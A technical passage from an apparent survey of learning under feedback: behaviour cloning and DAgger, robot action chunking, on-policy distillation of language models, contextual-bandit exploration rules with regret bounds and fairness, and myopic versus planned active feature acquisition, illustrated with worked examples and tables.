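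Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game using logarithmic loss, the standard loss for classification. After they adjusted for the larger rewards available in longer runs, the gap between the policies' rewards and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task. They also prove that asking the expert for more labels can't improve on cloning in general without further assumptions about the candidate policies.

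The result requires the learner to use the same policy at every step, because a separate policy for each step brings back the factor of $T^2$. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable if the expert acts partly at random. Most importantly, the main analysis assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's. If even the best candidate differs from the expert at a rate of 1 percent per step, longer demonstrations can't lower that rate, and the errors can compound as they do in Kääriäinen's example.

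Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *To Distill or Decide?* that this condition matters in practice. In their simulations of a walker, a dog and a humanoid, the expert had access to the simulator's exact state, but the learner had only a few recent observations and so couldn't copy the expert perfectly. They varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps and adjusted for total reward and average prediction error. The clone's loss still rose strongly with length, while DAgger's rose less.

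Song and colleagues suggest that a learner's inability to represent the expert's policy may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. Their evidence is indirect because it relies on a comparison with Foster and colleagues' experiments, which used similar but not identical tasks. DAgger performed best on all three tasks, while behavior cloning was competitive on the walker task but fell short on the dog and humanoid tasks.

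### Continuous actions

Unlike a program that chooses between 0 and 1, which can match an expert exactly on most steps, a robot arm that chooses an angle is nearly always off by a little. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that these small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the expert's behaviour is smooth.

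As a simplified example, suppose a robot's distance from its path shrinks by 20 percent per step if the robot does nothing. The expert also pushes it towards the path by half the distance, which leaves 30 percent of the distance after each step. The robot could have either of two motors, and a command that pushes it towards the path with one motor pushes it away with the other. The right steering rule therefore depends on the motor, but demonstrations that never leave the path don't show which rule is right. If the learner uses the rule for the wrong motor, the distance becomes $0.8+0.5=1.3$ times as large at each step, and an error of 1 millimetre grows to 190 millimetres in 20 steps.

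The actual proof similarly pairs two systems with two experts. Each expert stabilises its own system but not the other, and the demonstrations contain too little information to tell the pairs apart. Any smooth policy that copies the expert's recorded actions well makes one of the systems unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would copy those actions poorly. In a simulation of such a system, taking no action or random actions produced larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller ones in the end.

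The theorem covers any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, chooses each action from the current state alone, and has no randomness that depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complex policies, or demonstrations spread widely enough around the path, can avoid the problem in their example. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that learns from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth.

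### Looking less often, or recording more mistakes

In action chunking, now common in robotics, a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before using any new observations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable when left alone.

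For example, at a distance of 1 millimetre, the robot with the wrong rule predicts that each push will leave 30 percent of the distance, so it plans pushes of 0.5, 0.15, 0.045, 0.014 and 0.004. They all go the wrong way, but they soon become too small to matter, and the distance shrinks by itself. The table compares this plan with choosing a new push at every step.

| Steps taken | New push at every step | Chunks of five pushes |
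|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 mm | 1.30 mm |
| 3 | 2.20 mm | 1.00 mm |
| 5 | 3.71 mm | 0.65 mm |
| 20 | 190 mm | 0.18 mm |

The robot has to carry out the whole chunk of predicted actions. If it predicts five pushes but makes a new plan after the first, the error grows as before. In a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. But chunking was disastrous for a simulated running robot, which is unstable without constant corrections.

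For unstable systems, they recommend disturbing the expert during some demonstrations. The robot carries out the expert's action plus random noise, but the dataset records the action the expert intended. The data therefore include examples of the expert recovering from small deviations. Their theorem uses an equal mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations, and its bound on the squared error grows only in proportion to $T$.

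On the running robot, cloning performed about as well as DAgger when enough noise was added to the demonstrator's actions, without running the learner during data collection. Performance collapsed when the noisy actions were recorded as labels instead of the intended ones. The training data therefore don't have to be on-policy, provided the demonstrations include the kinds of deviation that the learner's errors will cause.

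### Demonstrators with memory

Chunks may also help for reasons other than reducing compounding errors. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that chunks mainly make up for the robot's lack of memory. A person might pause before gripping a table leg. A robot that has only the last two camera images can't tell how long it has already paused, so it may keep pausing indefinitely. A long enough chunk carries it past the pause.

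One study compared human demonstrators with automated experts that had no hidden memory, on four simulated tasks. With human demonstrations, action chunks of intermediate length worked best. With the automated experts, choosing a new action at every step was best on all four tasks.

To measure the role of compounding errors, researchers varied the amount of data in a furniture-assembly task. With only 100 demonstrations from an expert without memory, chunks of four actions worked best, which suggests that compounding errors mattered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 favoured shorter chunks only slightly. Three rounds of human corrections, in a variant of DAgger, had a similarly small effect for this expert and no noticeable effect for an expert with memory, because the corrections depended on memory. Giving the robot more past images worked better. With 1,000 demonstrations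 from the expert with memory, the best policy with 12 to 20 images succeeded 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for the best policy with two images.

These tests measured which chunk length worked best, but more data or corrections could reduce compounding errors at every length without changing the best one. Overall success did sometimes improve. The main comparison also comes from a single simulated task. Zeng and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues about the tool-hanging result and suspect it reflects a small training set or an expert that succeeded only about 70 percent of the time.

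The demonstrator's memory is missing from the robot's input, just as a judge's private impressions are missing from bail records.

### Language models that learn from their own text

Language models write one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers often train a small student model to copy a large teacher, a process called distillation. Conventionally, the student learns from text the teacher wrote, which is behaviour cloning. When the student later writes its own text, an early mistake can lead to passages unlike any in its training data, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case bound of order $L^2\varepsilon$ for a text of $L$ tokens, the counterpart of $T^2\varepsilon$.

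On-policy distillation applies DAgger's remedy. The student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), which uses the method to restore reasoning ability in heavily compressed models, traces the idea to Ross and colleagues' work. Because the teacher is another model, it can label every token without taking up a person's time.

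*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a common form of the training objective, which the student minimises:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to a text $x$. The sum covers all possible texts, and training estimates it from texts the student writes. If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that answer adds $0.5\times\log 50\approx 2$ to the objective. If the probabilities are swapped, the answer contributes only about $-0.04$. The objective therefore strongly discourages answers that are unlikely under the teacher, but it puts little direct pressure on the student to learn good answers it rarely writes, much as a greedy learner gets little feedback about options it seldom tries.

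Feedback on one token at a time may also be too little to show the student how to continue after a mistake. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) has the teacher write several tokens starting at selected points in the student's answer. Longer continuations give clearer guidance, but each extra token takes the text further from what the student would have written, so the method limits their length.

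The experimental evidence for on-policy distillation is mixed. *DistillLens* (2026) compared methods on five instruction-following datasets, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. On-policy methods scored higher than training on fixed text but were usually slower to train, because the student had to generate new text. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that carefully tuned training on the teachers' text could match on-policy distillation at combining several teachers' skills. It also cites work in which ordinary training on expert text was enough when student and teacher started from the same base model.

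Foster and colleagues' theory probably explains why cloning worked well here. Tokens are discrete, training uses the logarithmic loss, and a student built from the same base model can probably represent its teacher closely. A heavily compressed student may not be able to, so on-policy training could help it more.

### Collecting data where the robot fails

In robotics, a person often has to label the situations the learner gets into, and that person's time is limited, so it matters which situations they see. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose operator places the objects before each attempt and takes over if the robot goes wrong. In one example, the policy succeeded 86 percent of the time, but a quarter of the starting positions accounted for 95 percent of its failures. If all positions are equally common, the policy fails about 53 percent of the time in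 that quarter and 1 percent elsewhere. An operator who spreads attempts evenly would use three quarters of them on positions where the robot rarely needs help.

The Mulligan method first tests the current policy from new starting positions. In the next round of training, some attempts begin at a subset of the positions where the policy failed, and the rest begin as far as possible from any position already used. These distant starts can reveal failures that earlier tests missed.

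If the robot makes a serious mistake, the operator corrects it and then demonstrates the whole task again from the same start. When a robot drops an object, a DAgger-style correction shows it how to pick the object up again, while the full demonstration shows it how to carry the object without dropping it. The full demonstrations helped most at the beginning. On a task of putting a pen in a holder, the robot succeeded 38 percent of the time after one round with the full demonstrations and 14 percent without them. After two rounds, the success rates were about the same.

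Ankile and colleagues compared Mulligan with evenly spread collection on three real tasks, giving each method the same number of training attempts. The last column shows results with a second model added, which estimates how promising each action is and picks the best one.

| Task | Even collection, all rounds | Mulligan, all rounds | Even collection, final round | Mulligan, final round | Mulligan with action scoring, final round |
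|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a pen in a holder | 34.3% | 46.0% | 42% | 64% | 76% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 40.6% | 51.4% | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| Fit a cable into two clips | 11.0% | 17.0% | 18% | 28% | 34% |

The results across all rounds are the best evidence for the collection rule itself, with statistically significant differences on all three tasks. The final-round results come from only 50 attempts per method, and Mulligan's advantage in that round is significant only for the pen, with or without action scoring. In a simulated task that became easy for both methods, the collection rule's advantage shrank from 8.5 percentage points after one round to 1.8 after three.

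Mulligan requires someone to choose and set up the starting positions. A robot working alone would have to wait for difficult positions to occur or move into them itself.

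## Adding exploration to a supervised predictor

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any situation the learner reaches. A news site that shows each visitor one article has no such expert. It can record whether the visitor reads that article, but not whether they would have read a different one. One way to handle this kind of problem, called a contextual bandit, is to use an ordinary regression model to predict the reward of each action and a separate rule to choose an action based on those predictions.

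### What regression guarantees on adaptive data

If the model family contains the truth, least squares stays accurate on the data it collects, even when earlier results influenced every choice. Attias, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private*, prove this for a learner that picks the best-fitting function from a finite list $\mathcal F$. The list includes the true function $f^*$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and cases come independently from a fixed population. The policy $\pi_s$ in round $s$ may depend on the whole history. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fit $\hat f_t$ after every round $t$ satisfies

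$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi_s}\Big[\big(\hat f_t(x,a)-f^*(x,a)\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;24\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 functions and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 238, and it doesn't grow with $t$. The average squared error is therefore at most 0.024 after 10,000 rounds and 0.00024 after a million. A list of a million functions would raise the right-hand side only to about 403.

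The proof compares each rival function with the true one. In any round, a rival's squared error exceeds the true function's, on average, by the squared difference between their predictions for the chosen action. This holds given any history, however that history affected the choice. A rival that is far from the truth on the collected data will almost certainly fit worse, so the learner won't select it.

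The bound is weak for actions the policy rarely takes. If an action has a propensity of 1 percent in every round, 10,000 rounds provide about 100 trials of it, and the bound allows a squared error of up to 2.4 for that action, which is no constraint when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For an action with a propensity of zero, the bound sets no limit on the error. The exploration rule has to compensate for this weakness.

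### Four rules for the same decision

Suppose the model predicts that a visitor will read article A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.5 and C with probability 0.2. The site has shown A often, so A's prediction has a standard error of 0.025, compared with 0.1 for B and 0.15 for C. A greedy learner would show A. The table gives the probability of showing each article under four exploration rules.

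| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, exploring 10 percent of the time | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| Optimism, with an allowance of two standard errors | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Posterior sampling | 83% | 17% | Under 1% |
| Inverse gap weighting, with $\gamma=20$ | 71% | 20% | 9% |

Epsilon-greedy needs only the predictions, but it tests C as often as B, even though C looks much worse. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) bounds the regret of this method. Let $K$ be the number of actions, $T$ the number of rounds and $E$ the regression method's total squared error. Exploring at rate $\varepsilon$ adds at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret, and wrong predictions add at most about $\sqrt{KTE/\varepsilon}$. The best $\varepsilon$ balances these two terms and gives regret of order $(KE)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$.

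Under optimism, the learner picks the action with the highest reward that the data still allow, as the adaptive lender did with its allowance for uncertainty. It keeps every function that fits the past data almost as well as the best one, then scores each action by the highest reward any of them predicts. In the example, B scores 0.70, A 0.65 and C 0.50, so the learner picks B. The rule works well for linear models. With $d$ features, the regret of the standard linear version, LinUCB, is of order $d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, because each trial also provides information about actions with similar features.

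With other models, an optimistic learner can explore far too much. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin's monograph, a good action always earns 0.5 and a bad one always earns 0. The list of candidates contains the truth and one rival for each of $N$ kinds of case. Each rival matches the truth except on its own kind of case, where it predicts 0 for the good action and 1 for the bad one. When a kind of case first appears, nothing in the data contradicts its rival, so the optimistic learner tries the bad action and loses 0.5. With 10,000 kinds of case, it loses at least 5,000 in total once all of them have appeared. The difficulty of regression, by contrast, depends on the logarithm of the list's length, which is only about 9.

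Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, draws a function at random according to its probability given the data, then picks the action that this function ranks best. It shows article B about one time in six because B has about that chance of being the best. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) points out that without strong assumptions about the functions, the regret of both optimism and posterior sampling can grow in proportion to the length of the list. Posterior sampling is also efficient only for simple models, and the approximations developers use for other models mostly lack strong guarantees.

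Inverse gap weighting needs no estimate of uncertainty. Abe and Long introduced it in 1999 for linear models. If $\hat y(a)$ is the predicted reward of action $a$ and $\hat a$ is the action with the highest prediction, every other action has probability

$$p(a)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,\big(\hat y(\hat a)-\hat y(a)\big)},$$

and $\hat a$ gets the rest. With $K=3$ and $\gamma=20$, B has probability $1/(3+20\times0.1)=0.20$ and C has probability $1/(3+20\times0.4)\approx0.09$, which leaves 0.71 for A. A larger $\gamma$ means less exploration. At $\gamma=200$, B's probability falls to 4 percent and C's to 1 percent.

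### How a regression guarantee becomes a regret guarantee

If the predictions are right, the gap weights limit the average loss from exploring. An action that is worse than the best by $g$ has a probability below $1/(\gamma g)$, so it adds less than $1/\gamma$ to the average loss per round, however bad it is. In the example, the average loss from exploring is $0.20\times0.1+0.09\times0.4\approx0.056$ per round, and with two worse actions it could never exceed $2/20=0.1$.

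If the predictions are wrong, the same probabilities make the error appear in the data. Suppose the model predicts 0.2 for C, but the true value is 0.9. The site shows C in 9 percent of rounds, so the mistake adds $0.09\times0.7^2\approx0.045$ to the expected squared error per round. A regression method that guarantees a total squared error of at most 10 can't keep making the mistake for more than about 220 rounds. Under epsilon-greedy, which shows C 3.3 percent of the time, the limit would be about 600 rounds. A greedy learner never shows C, so it could make the mistake forever.

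Foster and Rakhlin combine these two facts in an algorithm called SquareCB. For a version of the rule with slightly different constants, their later monograph proves that in every round

$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\frac{K}{\gamma}+\gamma\times\text{expected squared error}.$$

The squared error here covers the actions that the rule itself picks, and the inequality holds for any predictions and any true rewards. Adding it up over $T$ rounds gives a total of at most $KT/\gamma+\gamma E$. The best choice is $\gamma=\sqrt{KT/E}$, and the bound becomes

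$$2\sqrt{K\,T\,E}.$$

With three actions, a million rounds and $E=10$, $\gamma$ is about 550 and the regret is at most about 11,000, or 0.011 per round. The bound for epsilon-greedy is about 31,000, ignoring constants.

The reduction works with any regression method that has an error guarantee, and a more accurate method lowers the regret bound. Documented users of SquareCB or its weighting rule include Uber, Adyen and Expedia. The rule also gives every action a known, positive propensity, so analysts can reweight the data later. But with $\gamma=550$ the smallest propensity can be about 0.2 percent, which would mean weights of around 550.

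### From online to ordinary regression

SquareCB's guarantee requires an online regression method, which must predict each outcome before seeing it and keep its total error small even if an adversary chooses the cases. Efficient online methods exist for linear models and some others. For a general list of functions, the known method requires computation proportional to the list's length in every round.

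*Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) shows that ordinary least squares is enough. Its algorithm, FALCON, fits a model to all the data so far, then uses that fit and the gap weights for a whole block of rounds. If each block ends at twice the round number where the previous block ended, a million rounds take about 20 fits. If the learner knows the number of rounds in advance, about five fits are enough. FALCON raises $\gamma$ in proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so it explores most at the beginning.

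This makes the proof harder. An ordinary regression guarantee covers the actions the old policy took, but each new fit changes the policy, which may then favour actions that were rare in the training data. SquareCB's analysis can treat each round separately, whereas Simchi-Levi and Xu have to show how exploration in early blocks improves later choices. Unlike SquareCB, they also need to assume that the cases come independently from one fixed population. Their guarantee would not cover a news site whose readership changes from week to week.

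Attias and colleagues show that a learner doesn't need the gap formula either. Their algorithm starts with equal probabilities. After each refit, it multiplies every action's probability by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{predicted loss}}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $\eta$ is a small step size and the loss is 1 minus the reward. If the predictions for A, B and C stayed the same and $\eta$ were 0.01, the probabilities would be 39, 35 and 26 percent after 100 updates, and 72, 27 and 1 percent after 1,000.

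Because these probabilities depend on the sum of all past predictions, one bad fit can't eliminate an action. The learner keeps trying each action for a while, which gives the regression time to correct a serious underestimate. Attias and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal F|}$, up to logarithmic factors. This nearly matches FALCON's bound, again for cases from a fixed population. Earlier work had proved such a result only for a version with an exploration bonus, which favours actions the learner has seldom tried and can take a lot of computation.

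### A comparison on 100 datasets

Attias and colleagues also compared several of these rules on 100 public classification datasets, which they turned into bandit problems. Each class was an action, and the learner found out only whether the class it picked was correct. The datasets had 2 to 10 classes and between 1,000 and about 90,000 cases, and all methods used linear or logistic regression.

With ordinary regression, gradual updates with an exploration bonus did best. The other methods, including SquareCB, LinUCB and gradual updates without a bonus, performed about equally well. AdaCB, which discards actions that its confidence bounds rule out and applies gap weights to the rest, was slightly the best of these.

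The differences were larger when the researchers added random noise to the regression to protect the privacy of people in the data. The version with a bonus then beat each rival on roughly 70 to 95 percent of the datasets. SquareCB and the plain gradual updates came next, while LinUCB, AdaCB and another method based on confidence bounds came last. Attias and colleagues suggest that these three did worse because they also relied on a noisy estimate of uncertainty. A site with very inaccurate predictions might see a similar pattern, although privacy noise is only one kind of error.

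The results depend on tuning that a live system couldn't do, because the researchers used the final results to choose each method's settings for each dataset. They tried 320 combinations for AdaCB but only 50 for the plain gradual updates, which could explain AdaCB's slight lead. The version with a bonus was a faster approximation of the one they analysed, and the comparison didn't include epsilon-greedy or posterior sampling.

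### Wrong models, many actions and delayed effects

The regret guarantees above assume that the model family contains the true function. Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, study what happens when it doesn't. Let $b$ be the typical error of the best function in the family, counting the worst action in each case. The regret bound then has an extra term of order

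$$b\,\sqrt d\;T,$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe an action, or $K$ if the actions are unrelated. With $b=0.02$ and $d=25$, the extra loss is about 0.1 per round. This is five times the model's own error, and more data don't reduce it.

For linear models, no algorithm can avoid this term in general. Earlier methods also needed the value of $b$ in advance to explore cautiously enough, although it doesn't seem possible to determine it from the data. Foster and colleagues remove this requirement by running several copies of the algorithm, each tuned to a different $b$, and learning which copies to rely on.

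A very large number of actions creates a separate difficulty. SquareCB's regret bound grows with $\sqrt K$, so having a hundred times as many actions makes the bound ten times as large. Some growth in regret is unavoidable. Suppose one article in a million earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0.5. Trying an article that earns 0.5 rules out only that article, so the learner needs about half a million trials on average to find the best one, even if rewards contain no noise.

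A learner can handle a large set of actions when feedback on one action also tells it about others. A site that shows 5 of 50 articles has about 2.1 million possible selections, but it can learn from each article's clicks separately. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) tests this approach on two public ranking tasks, using a version of SquareCB. That version collected more reward than the other learners, which included LinUCB and epsilon-greedy. An older version of SquareCB that received only the total reward of each selection collected the least, so the amount of feedback mattered more here than the choice of gap-weighting rule.

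The contextual bandit model also assumes that an action has no effect on later cases. Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, before it gets any reward. Until it first succeeds, both actions have the same predicted reward at every step, so the gap weights give each a probability of one half, and the robot succeeds about once in a million attempts. Foster and Rakhlin's monograph describes the theory of exploration as essentially complete for single decisions, at least for worst-case regret, but still developing for long sequences, where a model family that contains the truth is no longer enough to guarantee efficient learning and the learner has to plan several steps ahead.

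### Who bears the cost of exploration

Regret adds up everyone's losses, but it doesn't measure how those losses are divided among people. In the example with $\gamma=20$, 29 percent of visitors see an article that the model considers worse for them, and later visitors get most of the benefit. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a burden that future users impose on the current one. A greedy learner avoids imposing this burden, but it reliably learns well only if the cases are varied enough.

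Showing a reader a poor article wastes a few minutes. When a bad choice can do serious harm, even a small probability of making it may be too high, so Yang and colleagues set a minimum credit score below which a lender does not explore.

Exploration can also affect groups unequally. Raghavan and colleagues construct an example, based on driving directions, in which LinUCB's regret for a minority grows like $\sqrt T$ when the algorithm serves the whole population but stays constant when it serves only the minority. A slight change to the example reverses the result. They prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the two outcomes, so more data from a majority sometimes make a minority worse off.

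Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, examine how groups share the losses from testing the same option. Suppose both groups can use an option worth 0, group A can also use one worth 0.5, and group B can also use one worth 0.7. Each test of the worthless option loses 0.5 for a member of A and 0.7 for a member of B. Group A also needs about twice as many tests, because a smaller difference is harder to detect. The policy with the lowest total regret therefore has A do nearly all the testing. B learns from A's results and loses almost nothing, while A is no better off than if it had learned alone.

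Their alternative calculates how much lower each group's regret is than it would be if the group learned separately, then maximises the sum of the logarithms of these reductions. A division that leaves any group with no reduction gets the worst possible score. In a simulation of the two-group example with 3,000 rounds, this method spread the testing across both groups and raised total regret by 4.7 percent.

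They also applied it to warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Using data on 5,700 patients, they calculated the long-run regret of learning to choose between a low, medium and high dose. The table shows this regret, scaled to remove its growth over time, for three racial groups that the researchers labelled A, B and C.

| Group | Each group learns separately | Lowest total regret | Fair division |
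|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All patients | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C incurs 90 percent of that regret, only slightly less than it would incur learning alone. The fair division cuts C's regret by about a quarter and raises the total by only 1 percent, though group B's regret rises from 5.6 to 25.4. These figures come from a linear model fitted to the patient data and treated as the truth, so they are theoretical limits, not trial results.

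Other definitions of fairness would divide the losses from exploration differently. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) minimises the largest regret of any group, regardless of how each group would have done alone.

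## Planning several acquisitions ahead

A news site learns how a visitor responds as soon as it shows an article, but a doctor may order several tests before making a diagnosis, and each test is useful only if it improves that diagnosis. The problem of acquiring measurements of a case one at a time before predicting its outcome is called active feature acquisition. Some tests give no information about the disease itself but show which test to order next. A myopic policy, which values each acquisition only by its immediate benefit, has no reason to order such a test first.

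### Costs, beliefs and the value of a test

Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, describe this as a sequential decision problem. The state is the history $h$, meaning the tests done so far and their results. The policy can order another test $a$, which costs $c_a$ and reveals the result $x_a$, or it can stop. When it stops, a predictor $f$ gives a diagnosis, and the final loss measures the error. If $V(h)$ is the lowest expected cost from history $h$ onwards, then

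$$V(h)=\min\Big\{\underbrace{\mathbb E[\text{loss}(f(h),y)\mid h]}_{\text{stop now}},\;\min_a\underbrace{\big(c_a+\mathbb E[V(h,x_a)\mid h]\big)}_{\text{order test }a}\Big\}.$$

The value of ordering a test depends on the value of the history it leads to, so the calculation starts from histories in which every test has already been done and works backwards.

The expectations depend on how likely the disease and each remaining test result are, given the history. These probabilities make up the belief state, and Bayes' rule updates them after each result. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80 percent of ill patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. A positive result raises the probability of disease to $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or about 31 percent. It may also change how likely the other tests are to be positive.

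In a hypothetical clinic, half of the patients are ill, and two genetic types are equally common. Scan A is always right for patients of the first type and gives a random result for the second. Scan B is reliable only for the second type. A genetic test shows the patient's type but gives no information about the disease. Each of the three tests carries a penalty of 0.1, and a wrong diagnosis carries a penalty of 1.

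| First step | Total cost if the doctor then stops | Total cost with the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Scan A or scan B | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Genetic test | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The best policy orders the genetic test and then the scan that works for that patient. A myopic doctor compares the figures in the middle column and orders a scan, which gives the right diagnosis 75 percent of the time. The doctor then stops, because no single further test would reduce the average error. The myopic policy costs 0.35 per patient, compared with 0.20 for the best policy.

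Three tests are easy to work through by hand, but 20 yes-or-no tests have $3^{20}$ possible histories, or about 3.5 billion, because each test may be positive, negative or not yet done. Aronsson and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Andreas Krause and Carlos Guestrin that finding the best policy is intractable in general, even if all the probabilities are known.

### The same problem with other final losses

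The same equation covers several fields that developed separately. In *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that three of them differ only in the loss applied after data collection ends. Active feature acquisition has the same structure.

| Problem | What the learner chooses | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian experimental design | The next experiment | Remaining uncertainty about unknown quantities |
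| Bayesian optimisation | The next candidate to evaluate | How far the best candidate found falls short |
| Active learning | The next item to label | Prediction error on future cases |
| Active feature acquisition | The next measurement of one case | Prediction error on that case |

The best observation can depend on the final loss. Measuring a drug that is certain to bind weakly may still be useful in experimental design, because it can help a chemist estimate how binding strength depends on structure. In Bayesian optimisation, the measurement helps only if it guides a later choice, since it can't directly improve the best drug found so far.

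Outcome labels aren't always necessary. In *Measure Less, Know More*, Jain, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) start with a pretrained model that converts a full set of measurements into a list of numbers. Their final loss is the squared distance between that list and the one the model produces from the measurements acquired so far. The resulting policy can serve several prediction tasks, including ones nobody had in mind during training.

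### The information-gain rule

In Bayesian experimental design, the final loss is usually the logarithmic loss. The best achievable expected loss is then the entropy $H$, which measures uncertainty and equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Looking only one step ahead, the benefit of a test is its expected information gain,

$$I(y;x_a\mid h)=H(y\mid h)-\mathbb E\big[H(y\mid h,x_a)\big].$$

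The usual myopic rule is to pick the test with the largest information gain per unit of cost. In the clinic, the doctor starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the disease. A scan provides 0.19 bits of information and the genetic test provides none on its own, so a doctor following the rule starts with a scan. If the budget allows exactly two tests, the doctor then ends with 75 percent accuracy whichever test comes second, whereas starting with the genetic test and then choosing the right scan gives 100 percent.

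Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *AFABench* how large this disadvantage can become. Their synthetic dataset, CUBE-NM, has eight equally likely classes and $n$ blocks of ten features. Only one block is informative about a given case, and a separate context feature shows which one. In the version without noise, every feature in the other blocks equals 0.5.

With two or more blocks, the best policy reads the context feature first and then needs 2.25 features from the right block on average. The first of these features settles the class in one case out of eight. In two cases out of eight, one more feature is enough. The other five cases take 1.6 more on average, which gives

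$$1+\tfrac28\times1+\tfrac58\times1.6=2.25.$$

The myopic rule skips the context feature, which initially has no information gain. Instead, it reads a feature in one block, then the feature in the same position in each following block. It can stop this search early only if it finds a value other than 0.5, which happens for three of the eight classes. With five blocks, the search takes three tries on average for those classes and all five for the others. The overall average is $\tfrac38\times3+\tfrac58\times5=4.25$ features for this first search alone, already more than the best policy reads in total. Schütz and colleagues prove that the myopic rule reads $13(2n+1)/16$ features on average in total.

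| Number of contexts | Myopic rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 17.06 | 3.25 |

Both policies in the theorem use the exact probabilities, so the difference comes entirely from planning. In practice a learner also has to estimate the probabilities and find the policy.

### When planning helps in practice

AFABench compares myopic methods, reinforcement learning and other planning methods on synthetic, medical, image and other data. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using the total penalty from each attempt. The benchmark tests hard and soft budgets separately. A hard budget sets the same limit for every case, while a soft budget penalizes each measurement, so the policy can take more measurements in difficult cases.

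Myopic methods were often among the best under both budgets. Many reinforcement-learning methods varied widely between runs. On CUBE-NM with five contexts, one of them learned to read the context feature fairly consistently, though not always first, and another never read it. With 51 possible acquisitions and only 600 training cases, these methods had few examples from which to learn a long-term strategy.

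AACO, a planning method that doesn't use reinforcement learning, did well under soft budgets on CUBE-NM, on an HIV treatment dataset and on images of clothing. It avoids the full recursion by finding the fixed set of measurements that would be best to buy now. In the clinic, that set contains all three tests and costs 0.3, because someone who orders a fixed set can't use the genetic result to choose a scan. AACO then buys only the measurement in the set that helps most by itself, and plans again using the result. It would start with a scan, and its average cost per patient would be 0.25, which is better than the myopic policy's 0.35 but worse than the best policy's 0.20.

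Schütz and colleagues conclude that many real datasets contain little delayed value, so planning may not be worth the computation. On the benchmark's diabetes, bank marketing and intensive-care data, even using a fixed set of features chosen in advance ranked among the top methods under a hard budget.

### A predictor that meets unfamiliar cases

The predictor is part of a second feedback loop. With 20 tests there are about a million possible combinations, so developers train one predictor to handle them all. They hide some results in each training record, often at random, and give the predictor a mask, which lists the visible results. Once the policy is in use, it chooses the masks, so the predictor receives a different mixture of cases than it did in training.

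For example, suppose that among patients with a positive scan, 90 percent of those with a high blood count have the disease, as do 30 percent of those with a low one. A predictor too simple to combine the two results, trained on equal numbers from both groups, would estimate a 60 percent chance of disease after any positive scan. If the policy orders scans only after a high blood count, the correct estimate after a positive scan is 90 percent.

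Like other shifts that affect only the inputs, this mismatch matters when the predictor is too simple or was trained on too few examples of the combinations the policy selects most often.

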